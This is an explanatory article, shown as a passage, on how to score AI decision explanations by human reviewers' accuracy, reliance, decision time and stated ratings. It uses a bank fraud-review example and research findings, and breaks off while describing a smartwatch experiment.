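# Scoring explanations of AI decisions by how human reviewers perform and what they say

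## What does it mean to score an explanation given to a human reviewer?

An AI system that proposes a decision for a person to review often displays an explanation of its output. Scoring that explanation means measuring how it affects the person who has to decide. For example, a bank's machine-learning model assigns a card payment a fraud risk of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's software holds the payment, and an analyst opens the case to release or refuse it. The analyst sees the score and a short list of the features that raised it: the customer is paying from a device new to the account, and the delivery address is in a different country from the card. In explainable AI (XAI), this list is called the explanation. The analyst is the reviewer, the person who sees the output and makes or confirms the decision.

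The bank cannot tell whether the list helps just by looking at it. Both features may have driven the score and still add nothing to what the analyst could already see in the payment record. The list might save a minute per case. It might also make a mistaken score more convincing, so that the analyst refuses an honest customer's payment faster and with more confidence. To find out, the bank has to show some analysts the score with the list and others only the score, then compare how often they are right, how long they take or what they think of the tool. The list can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

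### The main forms of explanation

The list in the example is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the responsibility for one output. LIME, a 2016 method, calculates these shares by making small changes to the case, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a much simpler model that holds only near that case. The simple model's weights are the explanation. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) judge LIME better suited to developers than to end users, because its output contains technical terms and mathematical expressions.

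SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose the fraud score is 0.10 with neither feature present, 0.30 with only the new device, 0.20 with only the foreign address, and 0.80 with both. The new device adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.40. The address adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

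Other explanations use real or hypothetical cases. An example-based explanation shows the reviewer similar past payments and how they turned out. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, it might say that the software would have let the payment through if it had come from a known device.

A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose. A language model can now produce one for almost any decision, but it may only loosely reflect the original computation. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, who treats explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid. In Clark's view, a machine may reach its decision through an opaque process and then justify it with a chain of facts and inferences. A reviewer can check such an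 argument, and even find the faulty step in it, without learning how the model arrived at 0.80.

Most research on reviewers concerns feature attributions. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They found feature importance in 58 studies, examples in 14 and counterfactuals in 8. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17. They collected the papers in May 2024, so rationales from language models are probably less common in the sample than in current products.

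### What reviewers do and what they say

Implicit metrics measure what reviewers do, such as how long they take to decide and how accurate their decisions are. Measuring accuracy requires a ground truth, which is an answer for each case that the evaluators treat as correct. Explicit metrics are based on what reviewers say when asked, usually through Likert items. A Likert item is a statement, such as "The list helped me decide", that reviewers rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

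The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback comes from the study of search engines and recommender systems. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces it to information retrieval and bases it on the person's purpose. People give explicit feedback when they enter a judgement through an interface, knowing that the system will use it as one. Feedback is implicit when people are doing their own task and the system infers a judgement from their actions. Implicit feedback was attractive because ratings are troublesome to collect, and Oard and Kim (1998), in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, asked whether it could replace them.

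In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues tested whether behaviour could substitute for stated satisfaction. They built a browser that logged people's activity in a workplace and asked them to judge individual pages and whole search sessions. Behaviour and stated satisfaction were associated. For single pages, the best predictions of satisfaction combined clicks on results, time spent on the results page, and how the person left a result or ended the session.

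That work used behaviour as an easily collected proxy for satisfaction. With explanations, behaviour is often closer to the target, and satisfaction is the proxy. A bank wants correct decisions, so an analyst's accuracy is close to what it cares about, and the analyst's rating of the list is at best indirect evidence of that accuracy. The association found in the search studies may not carry over to explanations, because a reviewer can be pleased with an explanation and still be wrong about the case.

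People may also change their implicit feedback because they know it is being recorded. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that many deliberately skip or click on posts to influence what the platform recommends next. They call this intentional implicit feedback. An analyst who knows that the bank times each decision could also change their behavior deliberately, and may have a stronger motive to do so.

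Most papers on explanations call the same pair objective or behavioural measures and subjective or self-reported measures. In *SimXAI* (2026), for example, thirty lay participants questioned two conversational agents about a model trained on diabetes data. The objective metrics were the accuracy of the participants' answers, the number of conversational turns per correct answer, and signs of breakdown such as repeated questions. The subjective measures were an 11-item usability scale and a questionnaire asking participants to compare the agents. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) describes a version of the split in which the objective measures also include physiological signals such as gaze and skin response.

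Some surveys instead reserve "objective" for scores that researchers compute from the model and the explanation, without human participants. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, report this usage in earlier surveys, where the opposite of "objective" is "human-centered", but later apply "objective metrics" to participants' clicks and viewing times. Stumpf and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by labeling each criterion by source (human or model) and type (subjective or objective). Under their scheme, the match between an explanation and the model's actual reasoning is a model-sourced, objective criterion. A reviewer's understanding has a human source, and is objective if it is tested and subjective if the reviewer reports it.

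Suppose an evaluator asks the analyst what score the model would give a different payment, then grades the answer. The result belongs with the implicit metrics, even though the analyst has said something, because the question tests knowledge and does not ask for an opinion.

### The organisation that chooses and the reviewer who is measured

"User" is also ambiguous. In "user study" it normally means the people who work with the explanation, here the analysts. In "user-defined metric" it means whoever runs or depends on the review, here the bank. Such an organisation chooses the metric for its own use case, regardless of which explanation method it has bought or built.

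The bank and its analysts may want different things from the list. Managers may judge it by how many honest customers are turned away or how many cases are cleared per hour. An analyst may care more about whether the wording is clear at the end of a long shift. When the bank's evaluation asks analysts to rate clarity on a Likert scale, the analysts supply the ratings, but the bank has decided how much clarity matters.

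*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) gives a specific example of such a metric, the false positive rate when the reviewer has at most two minutes to think. The paper's experiments were not run for an organisation with such a need, so they used measures likely to matter in most tasks, namely response time, accuracy and a five-point rating of how easy the explanation was to use. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which reports tests on fraud analysts, treats the choice of metrics as specific to the task.

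### Three levels of evaluation

After deciding what to measure, a bank must choose whom to test and on what task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation that later reviews still use.

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores an explanation without testing it on people. The evaluator chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation contains, and calculates it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

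Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people and a simplified task. Participants can be lay people, which makes the experiment cheaper and the pool of participants larger. In one design, participants see pairs of explanations and pick the better one. In another, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In a third, they see the explanation, input and output, and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. In the prediction task, the correct answer is whatever the model would output, even if that output is wrong. For example, a participant who correctly predicts that the model will flag an honest payment gets full marks. The score measures how well participants understand the model, which may or may not lead to better decisions about payments.

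Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who do the real task. At the bank, its own analysts would decide on real payments. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count experiments in which experts do a shorter or partial version of the task. They want such studies to include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help people with the same task. This level of evaluation takes the most time and expert effort, and it gives the strongest evidence because it directly tests what the system is for.

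Implicit and explicit metrics can be used at both of the levels that involve people, since a lay participant and a fraud analyst can each be timed, scored and asked for a rating. It is uncertain whether results at one level hold at the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this among their open problems and imagined a large matrix with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. With enough cells filled, researchers could look for the factors that make tasks alike. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that this would be expensive, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. They suspected that one factor was time, since someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has seconds or minutes for an explanation, while a scientist may study one for hours. If they are right, rankings by volunteers who aren't under time pressure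 are weak evidence of which explanations would help an analyst with a queue of held payments.

### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

Most research on explanations doesn't involve human participants. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, reported a human study.

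Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that a higher share of papers, 11%, tested anything on people. They looked at 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and kept only those whose main claim was to study explainability. This stricter filter probably accounts for part of the gap. The percentage is approximate because a language model answered their questions about each paper, and its answers agreed with their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. The sample also leaves out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. Even so, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches the model, about five times the share that tested anything on people.

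Studies that involve people more often ask them about an explanation than observe how they use it. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies and counted 126 measurements of explainability. Thirteen of these came from logged behaviour, such as clicks on the explanation or time spent looking at it. The other 113 relied mainly on questionnaires and other self-report. The count largely excludes measures of how well people did their tasks, so it understates how often researchers record behaviour of any kind.

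The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues covers the task as well, and the picture is more mixed:

| What the study measured | Studies (of 82) | How |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 17 by self-report alone |
| Trust | 31 | 20 with closed questions |
| Usefulness | 25 | 19 with closed questions, 1 from behaviour |
| Performance on the task | 23 | mainly from results on cases |
| Efficiency | 12 | 8 by timing participants |
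| Satisfaction | 11 | all with closed questions |

Efficiency is among the least often measured qualities, although timing people is one of the easiest measurements to make. Only one study both timed its participants and asked them how efficient they had been, and it did not compare their answers with the recorded times. The samples are also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

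Researchers often ask participants to rate something other than the explanation. Mangold and colleagues found that only 26 of 65 user studies had participants rate the explanation's usefulness or their satisfaction with it. The rest collected opinions about the system as a whole or about the participants' own experience of it, but a reviewer may like a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Few of the questionnaires had been validated, meaning tested to see whether they measure what their designers intended. Of the 28 questionnaires on trust, four had been at least partially validated.

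The studies also share few methods. Kim and colleagues found that only 19 of 73 used an evaluation framework that appeared in any other study in their sample. Most research teams devised their own. Timo Speith, in another of the talks that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications, many of them synonyms or overlapping. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reports that no unified standard exists and that researchers pick metrics by their own sense of what suits the use case. Some of this variety is justified, because a bank and a hospital need different measures. But it also means that a bank choosing between two kinds of explanation can seldom look up which one did better elsewhere.

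Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 44.1% said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Only 11.8% had run a user study. Still, about three quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, although people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey.

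## How is a reviewer's accuracy measured, and what counts as the ground truth?

Accuracy is the share of cases on which the reviewer's decision matches the ground truth. Suppose an analyst at the bank decides 200 held payments, 40 of them fraudulent. A two-by-two table sets the decisions against the truth:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Released | 10 | 136 | 146 |
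| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The analyst correctly refused 30 fraudulent payments and released 136 honest ones, so accuracy is 166 out of 200, or 83%. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the analyst refused, 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of honest payments that the analyst refused, 24 out of 160, or 15%. Medical studies call recall "sensitivity", and they usually report specificity, the share of honest payments released, instead of the false positive rate. Specificity here is 85%.

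Accuracy depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewer. An analyst who released all 200 payments would score 80% and catch no fraud. In *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2022), radiologists looked for bleeding in a set of head scans that contained far more bleeds than a hospital normally sees. Without AI, their average accuracy was 87.7%. At a more realistic rate of 2 bleeds per 100 scans, it would have been 81.65%, because almost all the scans would have no bleed, and the radiologists did worse on those. With AI, their accuracy was 93.85% on the test set and would have been about 92% at the realistic rate. The apparent benefit of the AI therefore grows from 6 points to more than 10, even though the radiologists read each scan the same way. Recall and the false positive rate don't shift with the mix, which is a reason to report them alongside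 accuracy. They also separate missed fraud from false alarms, which may cost the bank very different amounts.

### Agreement with the AI and agreement with the truth

A reviewer who sees an AI's output can agree with the AI, with the ground truth, with both or with neither. Suppose the bank tests two explanations, A and B, on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 80 of them. With A, reviewers follow the AI on 76 of the 80 cases where it is right and on 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. With B, they follow it on 70 of the 80 and 6 of the 20.

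| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 84% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of cases where the AI was wrong | 70% | 30% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all cases | 14% | 6% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of cases where the AI was right | 5% | 12.5% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of all cases | 4% | 10% |

In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output necessarily gives the right answer. Accuracy is therefore 82 with A (76 plus 6) and 84 with B (70 plus 14). A bank that measured success by agreement would choose A, although reviewers make more mistakes with it.

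Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Studies use different denominators for these rates. As a share of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, over-reliance is 40 points higher with A than with B, but as a share of all 100 cases, it is only 8 points higher. The first measure shows how likely a reviewer is to accept an AI mistake. The second shows how much of the total workload goes wrong because reviewers accept AI mistakes. When all cases are the denominator, over-reliance, under-reliance and accuracy conveniently add up to 100%, but over-reliance falls automatically as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong on only 2 of 100 cases, over-reliance can't exceed 2%, even if reviewers accept everything the AI proposes.

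Which explanation scores higher also depends on the AI's own accuracy. If the rates at which reviewers follow right and wrong outputs stayed the same, B would lead by 16 points with an AI that was right half the time. The two would tie at an AI accuracy of about 84%. Above that, A would lead, because the AI would make few mistakes for reviewers to catch, while B's reviewers would still reject one good output in eight. Experimenters often fix the AI's accuracy by choosing which cases to show, so a ranking by reviewers' overall accuracy may not hold for a live system with a different error rate.

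With 100 independent cases per explanation, chance alone would often produce a difference of two, so this test could hardly establish B's lead. Chance would be much less likely to produce the difference in over-reliance, 14 of 20 cases against 6 of 20. Splitting the errors by whether the AI was right can therefore reveal an effect that doesn't show in the total.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that make this split. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer, because none of these measures shows whether people followed the AI at the right times. Only 22 of the 729 search results remained, and they sorted these into three competing views of appropriate reliance. All but two of the papers used novices as participants, so researchers know much less about how professionals'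 errors split.

### Automating the measures with OpenHEXAI

*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents free software for running this kind of experiment. A researcher picks a dataset, a trained model and one of six feature-attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. The software draws cases at random, computes the model's predictions and the explanations, and shows them to participants on a web page. Each participant passes an attention check, decides 20 cases and fills in a questionnaire. A script then compares the participants' decisions with the dataset's labels and the model's predictions, and reports accuracy, average time per case, over-reliance, under-reliance and two measures of whether errors fall unequally on different groups.

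Ma and colleagues tried the software on 371 people, about 30 for each version of the page. One task used German credit records, on which the model alone was right 67.5% of the time:

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case only | 49.7% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| Case and prediction | 62.4% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| The same, with LIME | 60.2% | 26.9% | 12.9% |
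| The same, with SHAP | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the percentages are shares of all cases. With SHAP, participants accepted a wrong model output in 19.8% of cases. Since the model was wrong in about a third of cases, they accepted roughly six in ten of its mistakes. Reading 19.8% as the chance of accepting a mistake would make them seem far more vigilant than they were.

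On this task, SHAP raised people's accuracy above both their own unaided score and the model's. It did not do so on the second dataset, which concerned criminal defendants. Accuracy there stayed between 53% and 58% whatever participants saw. Showing them the model's prediction raised over-reliance from 21.9% to 31.8% and lowered under-reliance from 24.8% to 13.7%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by about a point.

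In the first row of the credit table, the script computes an over-reliance of 19.2% for participants who saw only the case and had no AI output to rely on. These participants happened to make the same mistakes as the model. Some of the "over-reliance" in the other rows must also be coincidence, but we can't tell how much from final decisions alone.

### Recording a first answer

To measure reliance, reviewers can answer once before they see the AI's output and again afterward. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this requirement in its definition of reliance, on the ground that reliance is hard to conceive of unless the person has a prediction of their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four informative outcomes. If the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, the reviewer either keeps the answer or over-relies by switching. If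 the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, the reviewer either switches correctly or under-relies by keeping the answer. If the first answer matches the advice, the second gives no information about reliance.

Suppose that, for explanation A, reviewers had given the same wrong answer beforehand on 5 of the 14 wrong outputs they accepted. The correction excludes those 5, which leaves 15 wrong outputs that contradicted a correct first answer. Reviewers accepted 9 of these, so over-reliance is 60% instead of 70%.

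Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this design to test ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. They recruited 400 people online and gave them two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. After a first answer, each participant received advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The standard advice was a recommendation with a written rationale. A second version added a disclaimer that the reader should verify the information, a third highlighted words the model had generated with low probability, and a fourth gave the argument but left the reader to work out the answer. They made good and bad advice equally common.

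The analysis of reliance excluded every case in which the first answer agreed with the advice, which left 87% of the logic cases. It measured how often people followed good advice, how often they followed bad advice, and the ratio of the two. A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is good or bad.

| Logic questions | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
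|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer made people follow less bad advice, but people also followed a smaller share of the good advice, though this drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. None of the versions significantly changed accuracy on either task, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no significant effect. The disclaimer's advantage is not robust, because it did not reappear in the jar task.

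The answers people gave before seeing the model's advice also show how much more accurate they could have been with it. They were right on 36% of the logic questions before the advice and 46% after it. They would have reached 62% if they had settled on the right answer whenever either their first answer or the model's was right.

When reviewers estimate a number, they can move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers must decide how much movement counts as reliance. Bo and colleagues measured movement by the weight of advice, which is the change from first to final estimate divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone who guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of 0.5. People given the standard advice relied on 85% of the bad estimates if any noticeable movement counts as reliance, but on 32% if only near-complete adoption counts.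 Both figures come from the same answers, so a rate of over-reliance on a numerical task means little without the threshold used.

The design also has drawbacks. Dropping the cases where the reviewer's first answer matches the AI's also drops those where both are wrong. In those cases the AI's agreement may discourage a second look, and the bank loses money on them too. Asking for a first answer may also make people think harder than they would at work, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. A clinical study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 supports this concern. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming a view. If the bank's analysts normally see the fraud score as soon as they open a case, a two-step experiment will probably understate how much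 they rely on it.

### When reviewers ignore correct advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Under-reliance (rejecting correct AI predictions) reduced diagnostic performance more than over-reliance (accepting the AI's mistakes), although much of the concern about human review is about over-reliance. Under-reliance was also associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced under-reliance, and they helped most on difficult scans that did contain a bleed.

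The trial's final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases, and that correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise accuracy to 88% for someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time. But this figure covers only the cases where the AI was right, so it leaves out any harm from annotations on wrong predictions. The proportion of correct advice may also explain part of the main result. At 80%, participants had four chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice, so under-reliance could cause more errors in total even if people were less prone to it than to over-reliance.

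*Calibrating Reliance*, presented at a 2026 AI conference, found a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, across six kinds of examination. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 points, and ignoring good advice was both more common and more consequential than following bad advice. By contrast, Bo's volunteers accepted 56% of the bad advice and rejected 34% of the good when given the standard advice. They did little better than chance on the questions, so they had less reason than a radiologist to trust their first answer. A bank can't assume its analysts follow either pattern without measuring both kinds of error.

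### Differences between reviewers

All these figures are averages over people, and an average can hide opposite effects. If an explanation raises the accuracy of four analysts by 5 points each and lowers a fifth's by 15, the team's average still rises by 1 point. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found something similar in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, when they asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions cut the sonographers' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but some sonographers did worse with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that some radiologists improved with AI assistance while others got worse.

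A much larger study, *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026), compared human judgements of how alike two faces look with the similarity scores of six commercial and open-source face recognition systems. The nearly 4,000 participants also took a standard test of face-recognition ability. Those who did well agreed with the algorithms more, by at least 15% depending on the system, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* Agreement sometimes also varied with whether the faces were Black or white, and the pattern differed between systems.

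Police forces often have a person confirm the match that such a system proposes, so the result matters for choosing that person. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi argues that organisations need to measure how good their reviewers are, just as they measure the AI. That seems right, but the study recorded agreement about similarity and didn't test whether anyone caught a false match. Strong recognisers may agree with the algorithm because both are usually correct, and they could still share its errors on the hardest pairs.

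An evaluation of explanations should therefore compare each reviewer's performance across conditions. In the brain-scan trial, every participant worked under all three conditions, so no condition could look better just because stronger readers were assigned to it. When each person sees only one version, as in OpenHEXAI's groups of about 30, a few unusually able participants can make an explanation look better than it is. Adding people helps more than adding cases, because even a thousand decisions by one analyst don't show how other analysts would perform.

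### Where the ground truth comes from

Every measure described so far requires knowing the right answer, which experimenters often do. Bo and colleagues, for example, used the LSAT's answer key and counted 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans by hand. In most real review work, evaluators have to get the right answer from later events, experts or a proxy.

Later events are the most convincing source of ground truth when they show whether a decision was correct, as when a cardholder reports that a payment was not theirs. The report is still a proxy for fraud, because some customers never notice a small theft and some dispute payments they did make.

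Reports also take time, and until they arrive a fraudulent payment looks like an honest one. If customers have so far reported only 5 of the 10 fraudulent payments the analyst released, the bank will calculate a recall of 30 out of 35, or 86%, when the true figure is 30 out of 40, or 75%. An explanation introduced last month can look better than the one it replaced only because fewer reports have come in. The bank has to give both the same waiting period, or test them on old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

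A harder problem is that the bank sees outcomes only for some decisions. A customer may complain about a released payment, but a refused payment never happens, and usually nobody learns whether it was honest. The bank can therefore fill in only the "released" row of the two-by-two table. It can learn that 10 of the 146 released payments were fraudulent, but recall and the false positive rate also depend on the 54 refused payments. Counting every refusal as a caught fraud would always make a more suspicious analyst look better. Here, it would raise the analyst's accuracy from 83% to 95% and lower the false positive rate to zero, because the 24 honest payments the analyst refused would be counted as fraud.

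Old cases solve only part of the problem. If analysts in an experiment review payments that the bank once released, the bank can score both their refusals and their releases, because it knows how each payment turned out. But the sample leaves out the payments that earlier analysts refused, which probably include the most blatant frauds. The bank could instead release a small random sample of refused payments and see what happens. This gives an unbiased estimate but lets some real fraud through, and a hospital could not ethically do the equivalent with a suspected bleed.

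When no later event settles the right answer, experts can label the case. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* for detecting brain bleeds shows how much the methods for producing these labels vary. One study used a neuroradiologist's final report as the ground truth, and a second specialist re-read the unclear cases. In another, a trained student outlined the bleeding with semi-automatic software and a neurosurgeon settled the result, which the review calls a "surrogate" ground truth. When only unclear cases are re-read, the first expert's confident mistakes stay in the ground truth, and a reviewer who correctly disagrees with one is marked wrong.

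Experts will also disagree on some cases. Fleiss' kappa measures how much they agree, corrected for chance. Evaluators can take a majority vote, have the panel discuss each disputed case until it agrees, or drop those cases. Dropping them makes the labels cleaner and the test easier, but it may remove the cases where an explanation matters. In the brain-scan trial, the annotations helped most on difficult bleeds, so a test using only scans that every expert found obvious would probably have missed much of the benefit. Evaluators can also keep disputed cases and give partial credit. If three of five experts would refuse a payment, a reviewer scores 0.6 for refusing it and 0.4 for releasing it.

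Errors in the labels do the most harm when the AI makes the same errors. This can happen because developers often train a model on the same kind of record that later serves as the ground truth. If the bank's records count every past refusal as fraud, the model will learn to flag the honest customers whom analysts used to turn away, and its flags will match the labels. An analyst who recognizes the mistake and releases such a payment is then marked wrong, and the error is counted as under-reliance. Explanations A and B differ in accuracy by only two cases, so a few such labels would be enough to put the wrong one first.

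## What does decision time measure?

Decision time is the time between when a reviewer receives a case and when they submit a decision on it. Software can easily record it for every case, and unlike accuracy, it doesn't require a ground truth. A bank can know within a day whether an explanation has made its analysts faster, long before it learns how much fraud they missed. It is harder to know why they became faster, and the measured time depends on what the evaluators include in it.

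### When the clock starts and stops

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, participants used a set of written rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien. Lage and colleagues measured the time from when the task appeared until the participant pressed submit. That time includes reading the case and the rules, thinking, and entering the answer. It doesn't include rating the explanation, which participants did afterwards.

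In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a simulated smartwatch. Participants first watched a 30-second video that gave the facts of the case. Decision time ran from the end of the video until they accepted or dismissed the AI's recommendation, so it left out most of the time they spent on the case itself.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) displayed explanations word by word and timed decisions only from the appearance of the last word. For participants who saw a prediction without an explanation, timing started when the prediction appeared. Anyone who read along had done most of the reading before timing began, so long explanations look quicker to use than they are.

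In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) added text from a language model to charts explaining AI decisions. They did not treat the recorded time as a measure of mental effort, because the timer kept running while participants entered ratings and did not stop if they switched to another browser tab.

Suppose an analyst at the bank spends 20 seconds reading a payment record, 15 reading the list of features that raised the fraud score, 10 deciding and 5 rating the list. The four rules give four different times for the same piece of work:

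| What the clock covers | Study with this rule | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| From the case's appearance to the decision | *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* | 45 seconds |
| From the end of reading the case to the decision | Wang and colleagues | 25 seconds |
| From the full display of the explanation to the decision | *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | 10 seconds, if the analyst reads along |
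| All time on the page, ratings included | Truss and colleagues | 50 seconds |

Healthcare studies vary just as much. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list eight as measuring efficiency from behaviour. Seven of them timed people, and the eighth counted the minimum number of steps, such as links to click or questions to pose, needed to reach the correct answer with each tool. Most of the definitions quoted in the review don't specify when timing starts. According to one of the seven, completion time "does not measure performance" and may instead reflect engagement or effort.

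Evaluators also have to decide how to treat idle time. Lage and colleagues excluded six people who took more than five minutes over a single question, assuming they had been distracted. That is reasonable for a short online puzzle, but a bank analyst who leaves the page for six minutes may be on a coffee break or on the phone to the customer, and the call may be the most careful part of the review. Evaluators can log when the page loses focus, but they can't tell a break from a call unless they also log the other systems the analyst uses. They should set the cutoff before they see which explanation it favours.

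Lage and colleagues' decision to report times only for correct answers matters more for fraud review. It keeps people who guessed at random from looking efficient, but it would also leave out of the average any decision in which an explanation led an analyst to accept a mistaken fraud score in five seconds.

### Time on the case and time on the explanation

A single timer can't separate the time people spend on the case from the time they spend on the AI's output. Studies that record a first answer before showing the output can time the second answer separately. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) did this with 283 people online, who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw which facts had influenced the suggestion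 most, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

Participants took 1.9 times as long to give their second answer with highlighting as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, so Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how long each takes to read. Participants took about 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

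Even a separate timer measures only how long the explanation was on the screen. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the second answer. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This figure probably exaggerates the inattention, because the explanation was for the easiest case in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer.

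Another approach is to subtract the time people spend finding the relevant information. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality "X-ray" view with a flat minimap. People took longer overall with the X-ray view, but once the researchers subtracted the initial search time, people with AI assistance decided about 7% faster with it. The paper acknowledges that the remaining time is an imperfect measure of true decision time. For a bank, the subtraction could also hide an explanation's benefit, since the explanation may help by shortening the search.

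### The smartwatch experiment

Wang and colleagues wanted explanations that people could take in at a glance. They brought 44 people into a lab, showed them first-person videos of everyday activities such as cooking, and asked them to imagine wearing the camera. After each video, a language model recommended a digital action, such as opening a playlist, on a watch face drawn on a desktop screen. Each participant made 40 decisions, ten under each of four conditions:

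- a recommendation with no explanation;
- a recommendation with an explanation in ordinary prose, which they could scroll;
- a recommendation with a structured explanation, consisting of four short items with icons for the person's goal, activity, location and the object in use;
- the same structured explanation, shown automatically only when the system's confidence was low and otherwise behind a button.

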